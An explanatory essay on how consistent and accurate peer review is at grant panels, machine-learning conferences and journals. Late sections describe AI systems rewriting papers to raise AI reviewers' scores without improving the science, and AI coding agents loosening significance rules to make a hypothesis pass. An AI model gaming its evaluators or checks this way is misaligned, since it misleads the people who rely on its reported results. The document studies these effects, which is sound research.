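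Reviewers would agree more often about applications below the line than about those above it even if they recognized good and bad work equally well, so the gap alone does not show that they recognize bad work more readily. Individual scores averaged 2.77 with a standard deviation of 0.98, and the correlation between the two reviewers' scores was 0.23. If the scores were normally distributed, the two reviewers would agree on 76% of applications below the line and 43% of those above it, a gap of 33 points, compared with about 47 in the data. Most scores are worse than 2.0, so two reviewers will often both give such a score by chance, whereas many applications get above the line because of one very enthusiastic reviewer. If the line were at the average score, the same reviewers would agree on 57% of applications on either side.

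Roughly two-thirds of the gap follows from where Gallo and colleagues set the cutoff. The rest could be because reviewers find it easier to agree on weaknesses, or only because the scores weren't normally distributed.

For the same reason, funding decisions become less repeatable as money gets scarcer. Suppose two panels score the same applications independently, and each panel's average score has a reliability of 0.5. If each funds the top 30%, the second panel will choose about 52% of the first panel's winners. If each funds the top 10%, the overlap falls to about 32%, even though the reviewers are just as good.

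*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) summarizes a study by Graves and colleagues (2011), who estimated how much luck affected 2,705 Australian applications, of which 620 won funding. They repeatedly resampled the panel scores to imitate drawing different reviewers, and found that 59% of the winners would sometimes have lost. Only 9% of all the applications won every time. The 59% includes applications that lost in only a few of the simulations, so it isn't the share of wrong decisions. But luck can affect even the strongest applications. An earlier study by Mayo and colleagues (2006) estimated that if only two reviewers had read each proposal, an unlucky choice of reviewers would have left the top-ranked proposal without funding in 9% to 35% of cases.

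### Do the best scores go to the best projects?

Reviewers could agree and still be wrong, so some researchers have compared scores with what the projects later produced. Li and Agha (2015), reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, did this for 137,215 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. NIH gives each application a percentile, and lower is better. Among grants in the same field and year whose applicants had similar records, a percentile about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1%. The relationship was steepest among the best scores.

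Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much gloomier conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these grants, percentiles explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. When two grants differed in productivity, the more productive one had the better percentile only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17% produced no citations.

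The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because grants vary widely in how much they produce. In Li and Agha's data, the median grant led to 116 citations and the mean was 291, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% difference is about 44 citations at the mean, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Scores can therefore be almost useless for comparing two grants and still matter to a funder that awards thousands.

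Both papers also found the clearest signal at the very top. Fang and colleagues reported that grants at the 2nd percentile or better had significantly more citations than the others, but that percentiles from 3 to 20 did not distinguish between grants. The second conclusion may be too strong. Each percentile contains about 5,000 grants, and citation counts vary so much that a real difference of ten citations between neighbouring percentiles would be hard to detect.

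The grants with the very best scores did better than those just below them, which is encouraging for strong selection. If panels had given their best scores mainly to applications they overrated, those grants would have done no better than the ones just below, or would have done worse. But citations may be biased in the same way as reviewers' scores. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that the results for the top 2% may partly reflect the Matthew effect, the tendency of well-known scientists to get more credit for the same work. Fame could then raise both the scores and the citations. Li and Agha adjusted for applicants' publications, earlier grants and institutions, and most of the relationship between scores and citations remained, but these are imperfect measures of fame.

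### The missing results of rejected work

The bigger problem with all such studies is that funders see results only from the applications they funded. Comparing funded with rejected applicants wouldn't solve this, because funding itself helps people publish. Li and Agha therefore studied only funded grants, as did Fang and colleagues. According to Wang, Lindner and Nakamura (2015) argued that studying only funded grants is not a valid test of whether scores predict success.

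One reason is again range restriction. If most low-scoring applications go unfunded, the funded ones cover a narrow range of quality, so scores will correlate less strongly with results than they would across all applications.

The few low-scoring applications that do win are also unusual. A programme officer might fund one despite its poor score because the officer knows that the team has just made a breakthrough. If the project does well, the panel's score will look meaningless in the data. Li and Agha saw signs of this among the roughly 1% of grants with percentiles worse than 50, where worse scores went with more citations. Finally, funders often renegotiate a project after the review, so the work that produces the results may differ from the work the panel scored.

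The first two problems probably make panels look less accurate than they are, but they also make it hard to tell whether panels reject the most original work. Li and Agha thought panels were unlikely to systematically reject high-potential work, because winners with better scores tended to produce more influential research. That is an extrapolation, since a panel could rank conventional projects well and still reject unconventional ones.

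When extra US stimulus money became available, the heart, lung and blood institute at NIH funded 165 grants that would normally have fallen below the funding cutoff. Wang, Danthi and colleagues (2015) found no clear difference in citation impact per dollar between these grants and 458 that had made the cutoff. But the extra grants were smaller and shorter, and the institute still chose which ones to fund, so they don't show what typical rejected applications would have achieved. If projects just above and below the cutoff are about equally good, funders could award the last grants by lottery, as some already do.

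### What discussion does

Many panels meet to discuss applications before giving final scores. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) filmed four mock NIH panels with 42 experienced reviewers in total. The panels worked from the same pool of 25 cancer research applications. Sixteen had won funding at the first attempt, and the other nine were the original, unsuccessful versions of applications that later won.

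*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement between reviewers on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is no better than chance. Before the meetings, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion it rose to 0.67 within panels, but between panels it was −0.05. Discussion therefore brought reviewers closer to the rest of their own panel but not to the other panels.

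Pier and colleagues think that the reviewers on each panel came to agree on what the scores meant, partly by telling one another when a score didn't match the criticisms. Scores converged more in panels with more of this talk, though four panels are too few to establish a cause. Some of the disagreement between panels may be harmless. If one panel becomes stricter about every application, its scores will differ from another panel's but its ranking won't, and NIH percentiles compare an application only with others from the same panel. Discussion does more harm if it changes the ranking, because a persuasive reviewer who is mistaken can lead the rest of the panel to make the same mistake.

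NIH procedure makes this easier. Three assigned reviewers announce their final scores aloud, and the other panel members are expected to score within that range or say openly that they are going outside it. The average of a dozen final scores may therefore contain little more independent information than the three assigned reviewers' scores. A funder that calculated reliability from the final scores would get a high number that mostly measured how far the panel had converged.

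Other evidence suggests that discussion usually changes less than this. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, examined 24,897 proposals to a European Union programme and found that the score after a consensus meeting closely followed the average of the three reviewers' earlier scores. Wang describes a Finnish experiment by Fogelholm and colleagues (2012), in which two panels scored the same 65 proposals. The two panels' decisions after discussion agreed with each other no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores did. Carpenter and colleagues (2015) found that discussion moved about one application in ten across a likely funding line, more often below it than above it. None of these studies shows that the changes improved the decisions.

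### From applicants to AI models

Experts have to judge a grant application before anyone knows whether the plan will work. People who oversee an AI system would often be in the same position if it proposed research or other complicated projects. They would probably disagree about as much as grant reviewers do, and they would have the same trouble learning what the rejected plans would have achieved. Averaging several ratings should help them too, as long as they record their ratings before talking to each other.

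The reassuring evidence about top-scoring grants is harder to apply to a person approving a model's proposals. NIH percentiles are whole numbers, so the best category covers roughly the top 1% of applications, and the data can't show how accurate reviewers are within a more selective group. A scientist writes a few applications a year, but a model could produce millions of proposals. The winner might then have a rating that only one proposal in a million gets, and the approver's errors could be much worse at that level than in the top 1%.

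The scoring scale also partly protects grant panels from reviewers' mistakes. A reviewer can give several applications the highest mark but can't go above it, so a single misjudgment can raise a score only so far. A reward model usually gives scores on a continuous scale, so one output will nearly always score highest, even when the differences at the top are mostly error.

Applicants are also slow to learn what reviewers like. They get a handful of scores and comments, often months after submitting, and then have to write another application. A model in training can get a rating for every output, so reviewers are likely to make more mistakes on proposals from a model trained on their ratings than on people's applications.

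## Conference committees that reviewed the same papers

Funders seldom put the same applications through their whole review process twice. In 2014 and 2021, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, did this with a tenth of its submissions. The conference accepts about a quarter of submissions.

### The 2021 experiment

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe the later experiment, which they ran as conference organizers. They copied a random 10% of submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and its own area chair, who leads the discussion and recommends a decision. The committees did not know about the copies. Authors found out just before they received two sets of reviews, and the organizers asked them to answer each set separately.

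At that point 882 duplicated papers were still under review. Both committees accepted 99 of them and both rejected 462. Authors withdrew another 118 after seeing the reviews. The committees disagreed on the remaining 203, or 23.0% of the total. Committees choosing at random at the same acceptance rate would have disagreed on 35.1%.

The two committees made 401 acceptances between them, and in 203 (50.6%) the other committee rejected the paper. So about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review again.

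The 2014 results were much the same. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. They reversed 49.4% of each other's acceptances and kept 50.6%. This is easy to confuse with the 2021 result, in which 50.6% were reversed. With so few papers, the true share kept in 2014 could have been from about 38% to 62%. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the experiments, but the results don't suggest that decisions became less consistent.

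Half the list can be replaced without a comparable loss of quality, because many of the papers that drop off are about as good as those that replace them. In 2021 the two committees' average scores for a paper had a correlation of 0.586. If the committees' errors are independent, this correlation equals the reliability of one committee's average score, and in the normal model a committee with that reliability gets 77% of the true value that a perfect one would. But the committees share some errors, as grant panels do, so 77% is a best case.

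### When two committees disagree, is one of them wrong?

When two committees disagree about a paper, often neither is mistaken. The organizers showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews of the 203 papers they had disagreed on, and received feedback on 99. In 48% of responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. Some committees had valued the same contribution differently.

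In other cases one committee had missed something, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. The organizers accepted a duplicated paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. They rejected four papers for such flaws, including one that a committee had picked as a spotlight, an honour given to about 3% of submissions. Four is a small part of 203, but it leaves out any paper with a fatal flaw that both committees missed.

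Agreement between committees doesn't prove that their decisions are right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references. They argue that inconsistent mistakes may be preferable to consistent ones, which would shut out the same kind of paper every time.

### What happens when the conference is choosier

NeurIPS presents most accepted papers as posters and a few as spotlights or oral talks. Area chairs also marked the posters they would have been willing to reject and the rejected papers they would have been willing to accept. Beygelzimer and colleagues used these labels to work out how often the committees would have agreed under stricter and looser standards.

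| Papers counted as accepted | Share of submissions | Picks the other committee did not match | Better than chance | Better than chance, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% | 21% |
| All but borderline posters | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% | 32% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% | 35% |
| Also borderline rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% | 37% |

"Better than chance" measures how far the share of unmatched picks falls below the share expected from random choices. The organizers' first report, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* by Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, gave 3% for orals and spotlights, but the counts of papers give 8%. The last column shows the expected values if both committees' ratings are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.56, which reproduces the actual decisions.

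In the normal model, agreement falls from 35% better than chance to 21% even though the reviewers are no worse, for the same reason that grant decisions become less repeatable as money gets scarcer. The further fall to 8% could be due to chance. The committees chose only three of the same papers as orals or spotlights. The model predicts about six, but even if it is right, three or fewer would occur about one time in eight.

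Between them, the two committees made 54 oral or spotlight picks. In each case, the decision can be compared with the other committee's, which matched 6 of the picks, accepted 22 as posters and rejected 26. That is a rejection rate of 48%, compared with 51% for posters. If committees had given these honours to the papers they rated highest, the normal model predicts that the other committee would have rejected about 15 of them (28%). The difference is too large to plausibly be chance. The other committee accepted all six oral picks as posters, so all 26 rejected papers were spotlights.

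Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that choosing orals and spotlights is more subjective than scoring. The chairs who choose them also consider things like whether a paper will interest a broad audience. One committee could therefore give a spotlight to a sound but unexceptional paper on a popular subject, and another could reject it, without either misjudging its quality. Committees may also have given spotlights to papers they had overrated, as we would expect from the winner's curse. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody knows the papers' true value.

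Strict selection can still pick better papers when committees agree on few of them. In the normal model, two committees with a 3% acceptance rate would share only about a quarter of their picks, but each committee's picks would average 70% further above the typical submission in true value than picks at a 23% rate. The rejected spotlights are a reason to doubt that the real committees did so well. The organizers conclude that making NeurIPS much more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary, while accepting more papers might not make them noticeably less arbitrary.

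### Estimating disagreement from public scores

Experiments like these take a lot of reviewing work, since every duplicated paper needs a second committee. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) tried to get the same information from the public reviews of another machine-learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The data covered 36,113 papers and 134,912 reviews from 2017 to 2025.

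Huang fitted a statistical model that splits the variation in scores into reviewer noise and paper quality, meaning whatever a paper's reviewers agree on. Quality accounted for 38% to 58% of the variation, depending on the year. Huang fitted a second model to estimate how scores turn into decisions, then used both models to simulate two committees reading each paper. The two committees disagreed on about 20% to 25% of papers when each had as many reviewers as ICLR used that year.

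In the simulations, the second committee reversed a larger share of acceptances when both committees were more selective. With two reviewers per paper and the 2020 scores, it rejected 39% of the papers the first had accepted when each committee accepted 39% of papers, and 50% when each accepted 26%.

Huang found no robust trend in disagreement over the nine years, although submissions grew about 24-fold. With two reviewers in every year, disagreement rose by 0.62 percentage points a year, but about two-thirds of that rise disappeared when Huang included withdrawn papers. Nine yearly figures are too few to rule out a slow increase.

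The method did only moderately well when Huang compared it with the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. The real committees disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that weren't withdrawn. Huang's simulation gave 24.0% with three reviewers, which is consistent with the experiment, but 21.9% with four, which is not. NeurIPS probably used four. Adding some randomness to the area chairs' decisions raised the four-reviewer figure to 25.7%, so the original simulation may have been too low because it lacked that randomness.

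The test is also poor at detecting noisy reviewers. The simulation still fitted the experiment when Huang cut the share due to quality to 20%, but clearly failed to fit when Huang raised it to 70%. The comparison therefore shows that reviewers are not very consistent, but not how inconsistent they are. Huang also registered the analysis plan after starting to fit the models, and made several important choices after seeing results.

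The estimates of quality's share are probably too high. If each NeurIPS committee had four reviewers, the correlation of 0.586 between committees implies a reliability of about 0.26 for one reviewer, which is similar to the figures for grant reviewers. After adjusting the 2014 scores for harsh and lenient reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence attributed half of the variation to the paper and half to personal opinion. If half of the variation came from the paper, the average scores of three reviewers should have a correlation of 0.75 between committees, but the actual correlation was 0.55. Discussion may explain the gap. ICLR reviewers could revise their scores after reading one another's comments, and Huang's data contain only the final scores. Huang notes that a model fitted to those scores counts the reviewers' convergence as quality.

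### Scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether the papers that reviewers liked best became the most influential. Seven years after the 2014 conference, they looked up citations for all 414 accepted papers. The correlation between a paper's score and the logarithm of its citations was 0.05, not significantly different from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, for which the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones.

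Accepted papers have a narrower range of scores than rejected ones, so some drop in correlation is inevitable. If scores were normally distributed and equally informative throughout, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would imply one of about 0.15 among accepted papers. The observed correlation was 0.05, less than two standard errors below that. Reviewers may well be worse at judging the best papers, but these data don't establish it. For NIH grants, by contrast, the very best scores were the most informative.

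Reviewers also rated their confidence in their assessments, and this rating predicted citations better, with a correlation of 0.25 among accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers more confident and also attract more readers.

### Papers revised by AI to score higher

Authors revise papers to please reviewers. An AI system can do this much faster if it has a model that stands in for the reviewers, but noisy committees are hard to imitate. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) estimates from the NeurIPS experiment that even an ideal predictor would match only about 83% of a committee's decisions, while always guessing "reject" would match 74%. The paper's best model was right on 68% of ICLR papers in a test with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, and barely better than chance on papers with middling reviewer ratings.

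Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*, had a language model rewrite papers to raise their predicted impact. They first searched for review criteria that predicted citations a year later. The system then repeatedly rewrote each paper, scored the new version on those criteria and built on the best version so far. It could change the presentation but not the tables, and it was instructed to leave the results alone.

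People with or working towards PhDs in machine learning then compared 364 original papers with their revisions, without knowing which was which. Three people judged each pair, and a majority preferred the revision in 287 pairs (79%). So the higher-scoring versions usually seemed better to people whose opinions had played no part in the search. But the research was supposed to be the same in both versions, so this is mainly evidence of better writing. It doesn't show that the revised papers would be cited more. Papers that reviewers had clearly rejected also improved, but they levelled off at a much lower score than borderline ones, probably because rewriting can't fix a weak method.

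For other rewrites that raise scores, there is even less reason to think the papers improved. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes cosmetic rewrites that cost about 25 cents a paper and raise AI reviewers' scores without improving the science. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey, cites an average gain of 0.45 points from rewriting papers without changing their scientific content. It also describes AI-written manuscripts that received favourable AI reviews despite having no real experiments behind them.

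Revisions can do more when the system can run experiments. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, gave an AI system 25 rejected and 5 borderline ICLR papers and their code. Over five rounds, the system added comparisons, ran new experiments and rewrote the text in response to an AI reviewer, which saw only the current version each time. The reviewer's scores rose much more than when the system followed fixed instructions for reviewing its own work.

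The system could have raised its scores by learning what that reviewer scored highly, so Vats and colleagues also used a *fresh reviewer*, a second AI reviewer whose ratings had played no part in producing the revisions. It also scored the later versions higher. The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing experiments, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the paper's idea. It was told to keep each paper's central contribution, which partly explains why it resolved so few of the latter. These results are better evidence of real improvement than high scores for a cosmetic rewrite would be, but the two AI reviewers may share some errors.

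Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, show that a higher score can mean little when the changes are small. They had a language model rewrite single paragraphs in 198 ICLR papers and used automated checks to discard rewrites that changed the facts or the strength of the claims. They scored the rest with a simple classifier and two of the PaperScorer models. The classifier and one PaperScorer model ranked the original papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.72, but their correlation on which rewrites of a paper helped most was about zero. Even the two PaperScorer models, which agreed fairly well on the original papers, barely agreed on the rewrites.

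If some of the rewrites had been clearly better than others, the models would probably have agreed on them more often. When a PaperScorer model chose the rewrite it scored highest out of five, the score was less than two points out of 100 higher than with a random choice. Adding a single space to a paper moved the scores about half as much as an ordinary rewrite. Yang and Wang did not ask people to judge the rewrites, so some may have been real improvements that the scores missed.

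A more direct test would send original and revised papers to real conference committees. It would need many more papers than these experiments with AI scientists have used, because the committees' decisions are noisy. If revision raised a paper's chance of acceptance from 25% to 40%, researchers would need about 150 originals and 150 revisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

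## Journals: why published effects shrink when studies are repeated

Grant panels and conference committees mostly judge the work itself, but journal editors and reviewers also see a study's results, and they tend to prefer large or clear-cut effects. Results depend partly on luck, so a journal that selects on them also selects for luck. The effects it publishes will therefore be too large on average, even if every researcher is honest and every reviewer is competent.

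### A small effect and a noisy study

Suppose a course raises test scores by 0.20 standard deviations, a small effect. Researchers compare 50 people who take the course with 50 who don't. If many teams ran this study, their estimates would average 0.20, with a standard deviation (the standard error) of about 0.20. Here the estimate is the rating, the real effect is the true value, and the sampling noise is the error.

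By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when there is no effect. In this case the estimate has to exceed 0.39, so a study that estimated the effect exactly right would not be significant. About 17% of studies reach significance, and their estimates average 0.50, two and a half times the real effect. The other 83% average about 0.14. If journals publish only the significant results, the published average will stay near 0.50 however many teams repeat the study.

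| People per group | Estimate needed to pass | Studies that pass | Average estimate among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 | 17% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 29% | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 52% | 0.28 |
| 400 | 0.14 | 81% | 0.22 |

The share of studies that pass when the effect is real is their *power*. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* that the exaggeration always shrinks as power rises. It grows as the threshold becomes stricter. If journals accepted only results that chance would produce 0.5% of the time, 3.5% of the 50-person studies would pass, with an average estimate of 0.64. A stricter threshold would also keep out more studies of effects that don't exist, so it might still be worthwhile.

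Reporting a confidence interval doesn't fully protect readers either. A 95% interval contains the real effect in 95% of all studies, but in only 84% of the 50-person studies that pass.

Low power is common in medicine. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that when a clinical trial of median power reaches significance, it overstates its effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. Van Zwet and Cator plotted more than a million results from the medical database Medline and found strikingly few that were less than about two standard errors from zero, the threshold for significance.

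Readers can correct for the exaggeration by shrinking each estimate towards zero, just as multiplying a rating by its reliability gives the expected true value in the normal model. Van Zwet and Cator show that this shrinkage removes the bias in large estimates. But choosing how much to shrink requires knowing how much real effects vary in the field, and published studies are a poor basis for estimating that variation because journals have already selected them.

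### Is publishing like an auction?

*Why Current Publication Practices May Distort Science* (Young, Ioannidis and Al-Ubaydli, 2008) compares scientific results to bids for an oil lease. The average of many studies of the same question would be about right, but the most spectacular result is the one most likely to get published. Journals, as intermediaries, lose little when a result turns out to be exaggerated. The readers who rely on it, such as doctors, patients and funders, bear the loss. The paper cites a review of 49 highly cited papers on medical treatments. By 2005, later work had contradicted the findings, or shown the effects to be exaggerated, in a quarter of the randomized trials and five of the six non-randomized studies.

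Some critics scorned the comparison. In *Is Science Being Distorted* (2008), a post on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, Kent Anderson complained that it was unclear where the auction was. He also argued that journals reflect scientists' and funders' priorities rather than setting them. Stevan Harnad, in *Open Access and the Skewness of Science*, objected that nearly everything gets published in one of the world's 25,000 peer-reviewed journals. The statistician William Briggs made a similar point in *Peer Review Not Perfect*, adding that the top journals do get better papers.

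Anderson is right that nobody in publishing is in quite the same position as the winning bidder. An oil company that overestimates a tract's value loses its own money, so it has a reason to bid more cautiously next time. A journal has much less reason to change, which makes the problem worse. Anderson's point about priorities may explain why there are more papers on some diseases than on others, but it doesn't explain why papers about the same treatment overstate its effect.

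Harnad's objection matters less because it isn't true of disappointing results. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a study of antidepressant trials in which 98% of the positive trials were published but only 48% of the negative ones. Even if every study appeared somewhere, readers would still mostly see the selected ones, since by Harnad's figures 80% of citations go to the top 20% of articles. Briggs may well be right about the top journals, but a journal can choose better papers than its rivals and still publish exaggerated effects, as in the normal model.

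Young and colleagues acknowledged a more serious uncertainty: senior scientists may discount striking results in famous journals, just as experienced bidders sometimes learn to allow for the winner's curse. If scientists do this, the exaggeration misleads fewer people.

### What happened when researchers repeated the studies

The most direct way to measure the exaggeration is to repeat published studies and report the results whatever they are. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, did this for 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Teams chose from lists of articles published in 2008 and usually repeated the last experiment in the article. They used the original materials where they could and asked the original authors to review their plans.

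Of the original results, 97% were statistically significant, compared with 36% of the repeats. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell by about half, from 0.403 to 0.197. The strength of the original evidence was a better predictor of which results would hold up than the experience of either research team. That fits with selection, because a result that barely reached significance is more likely to have needed luck.

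SCORE, a larger programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, covered more of the social sciences. It began in 2019 and grew to include 865 researchers, according to The New York Times (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's repeats of 274 positive findings from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields from economics to education.

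For about half of the papers (49.3%), the repeat found a significant effect with the same pattern. This rate ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but there were only 13 education papers, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, and the repeat found a smaller effect for 80% of papers.

A repeat can fail even when the effect is real. The median repeat had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one originally reported. But if the real correlation is only 0.10, a repeat with 545 participants, the median size, will reach significance about 65% of the time. Tyner and colleagues also tried 12 other definitions of success, and the success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%.

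*Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) combined each SCORE repeat with the original result, using methods that allow for bias in the original. The combined estimates were much closer to the repeats than to the originals, but they still ruled out zero in 59% to 81% of cases, depending on the method. So many of the published effects are probably real but much smaller than reported.

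### Other reasons for the shrinkage

If the true correlation were 0.10 and the original study had 206 participants, the median in SCORE, publishing only significant results would raise the average published estimate to about 0.18. The median published correlation was higher, at 0.25. The comparison is rough because the studies varied greatly in size and in their real effects, but it suggests that the significance threshold may not explain all of the shrinkage.

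Some of the shrinkage could come from differences between the original study and the repeat. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and these choices could produce different results. Researchers can also make mistakes in the repeat.

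If such differences were random, though, they would strengthen about as many effects as they weakened. They would consistently shrink effects mainly if the original researchers had found conditions that made the effect unusually strong, so that almost any change would weaken it. Poor measurement or inattentive participants in the repeat would also weaken most effects. The SCORE teams tried to prevent this by using original materials and having other researchers review their plans in advance.

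The shrinkage also depended on where the data came from. When teams collected new data, the median correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.11. When they used existing data that the original authors hadn't analysed, it fell only from 0.13 to 0.10. Studies of existing datasets are often much larger, so luck would have less effect on the original estimate. However, about the same share of papers held up in both kinds of repeat.

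### Searching for an analysis that passes

So far we have assumed that each study has one analysis and that journals pick the lucky results, but the same data usually allow many reasonable analyses. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes how a researcher can try different ways of excluding data, coding variables and testing for an effect, stop at the first significant result, and report only that one. This is called *p-hacking*, after the p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there were no effect.

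If there is no effect, one test has a 5% chance of passing, but ten independent tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one pass. Analyses of the same data share much of their noise, so the increase is smaller in practice, but p-hacking always raises the journal's false approval rate above the 5% that honest studies produce by luck, even though the threshold hasn't moved.

A researcher gets a p-value within seconds, can try hundreds of analyses, and shows the reviewers only the most significant result. This is much closer to a model adapting to its approver than to a journal choosing among fixed submissions. The researcher doesn't have to be dishonest, because someone who looks for mistakes only when a result is disappointing is also searching for a significant one.

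Another part of SCORE examined the effect of analysis choices by holding the data fixed. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2026), at least five researchers independently reanalysed the original data from each of 100 studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses found nearly the same effect size as the original, and another 23% came reasonably close. The researchers reached the same conclusion as the original study in 74% of cases, found no effect or an inconclusive one in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%.

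In *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), the average effect fell from 0.73 in the original analyses to 0.49 in the new ones. Luck in drawing the sample can't explain this, because the samples were the same. The original authors may have favoured analyses that gave larger effects, or journals may have favoured authors who happened to choose them. The original authors may also have known their data better and chosen more suitable methods. Reanalyses of larger datasets were no closer to the original results, so bigger samples may reduce this problem less than they reduce sampling noise.

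Reviewers often can't see where these choices were made. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes 67 teams' attempts to reproduce the results of 64 recent articles from the original studies' materials. The teams fully succeeded 58.2% of the time when they started from the final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data. Many of the failures could be due to missing files, so they aren't evidence of p-hacking, but they show that a lot can happen to the data before the analysis a reader can check.

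*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) tested two AI coding agents by explicitly telling them to choose, among defensible analyses, the one whose result best matched a hypothesis. The agents mostly changed how they decided whether their estimates supported the hypothesis. In 5 of 20 runs, up from 1, one agent counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two estimates was significant. That rule keeps the significance threshold the same but gives the hypothesis two chances to pass. In another run, an agent loosened the threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10.

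P-hacking can be especially hard to detect when the research uses a language model, for example to classify texts. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking* points out that a researcher can try many prompts and settings and report the combination that gave the desired result. Anyone who runs the same combination on the same model may get that result again, which looks like confirmation even though the researcher chose the combination for its result.

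### Accepting a study before the results exist

The usual remedy for p-hacking is *preregistration*, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Parapsychology is an interesting test of this remedy because, if psychic effects don't exist, nearly every positive result is a mistake. *Study preregistration* compared studies from a registry run by the Koestler Parapsychology Unit in Edinburgh with ordinary papers. Results were significant for 16% of the preregistered hypotheses and 46.6% of those in ordinary papers, while chance alone would give about 5%. The registry still left room for selection, since only 38 of its 53 hypothesis-testing studies had posted results.

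For a *registered report*, the journal reviews the question and the methods before anyone collects data, as *Practical routes to preregistration* explains. If it accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the finished paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. Preregistration alone doesn't include that commitment. The researchers can add other analyses later, but only as exploratory ones. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have adopted it. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, trace the idea to a parapsychology journal that tried it in the 1970s.

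Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched the papers more closely, comparing each registered report with two papers from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as possible. O'Mahony also counted every hypothesis instead of only the first. *Preregistration in practice* summarizes two more comparisons, by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues, which grouped registered reports with other preregistered studies.

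| Comparison | Registered or preregistered | Ordinary papers | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | 44% | 96% | First hypothesis supported |
| O'Mahony | 35% | 62% | Average share of hypotheses fully supported |
| Toth and colleagues | 48% | 66% | Positive results |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% | Positive results |

The 96% rate of positive results is hard to explain without selection or p-hacking. Even if every hypothesis were true, the studies would need 96% power to reach that rate. Estimates of typical power in psychology are below 50% and perhaps as low as 35%, according to *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*. The 44% rate is more believable, because about 43% of results would be positive if half of the hypotheses were true and studies had 80% power.

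Preregistered papers also report smaller effects. Schäfer and Schwarz found a median effect of 0.16 in them and 0.36 in other papers. SCORE found a similar drop by repeating studies.

Authors might choose the registered format for riskier ideas, or to repeat findings they already doubt, which would also lower the rate of positive results. O'Mahony's matching reduces but can't remove this problem. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, a review of such reforms, found only 5 randomized experiments among 105 studies. The format doesn't seem to attract dull or careless work. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated registered reports as more rigorous than similar ordinary papers and no less novel.

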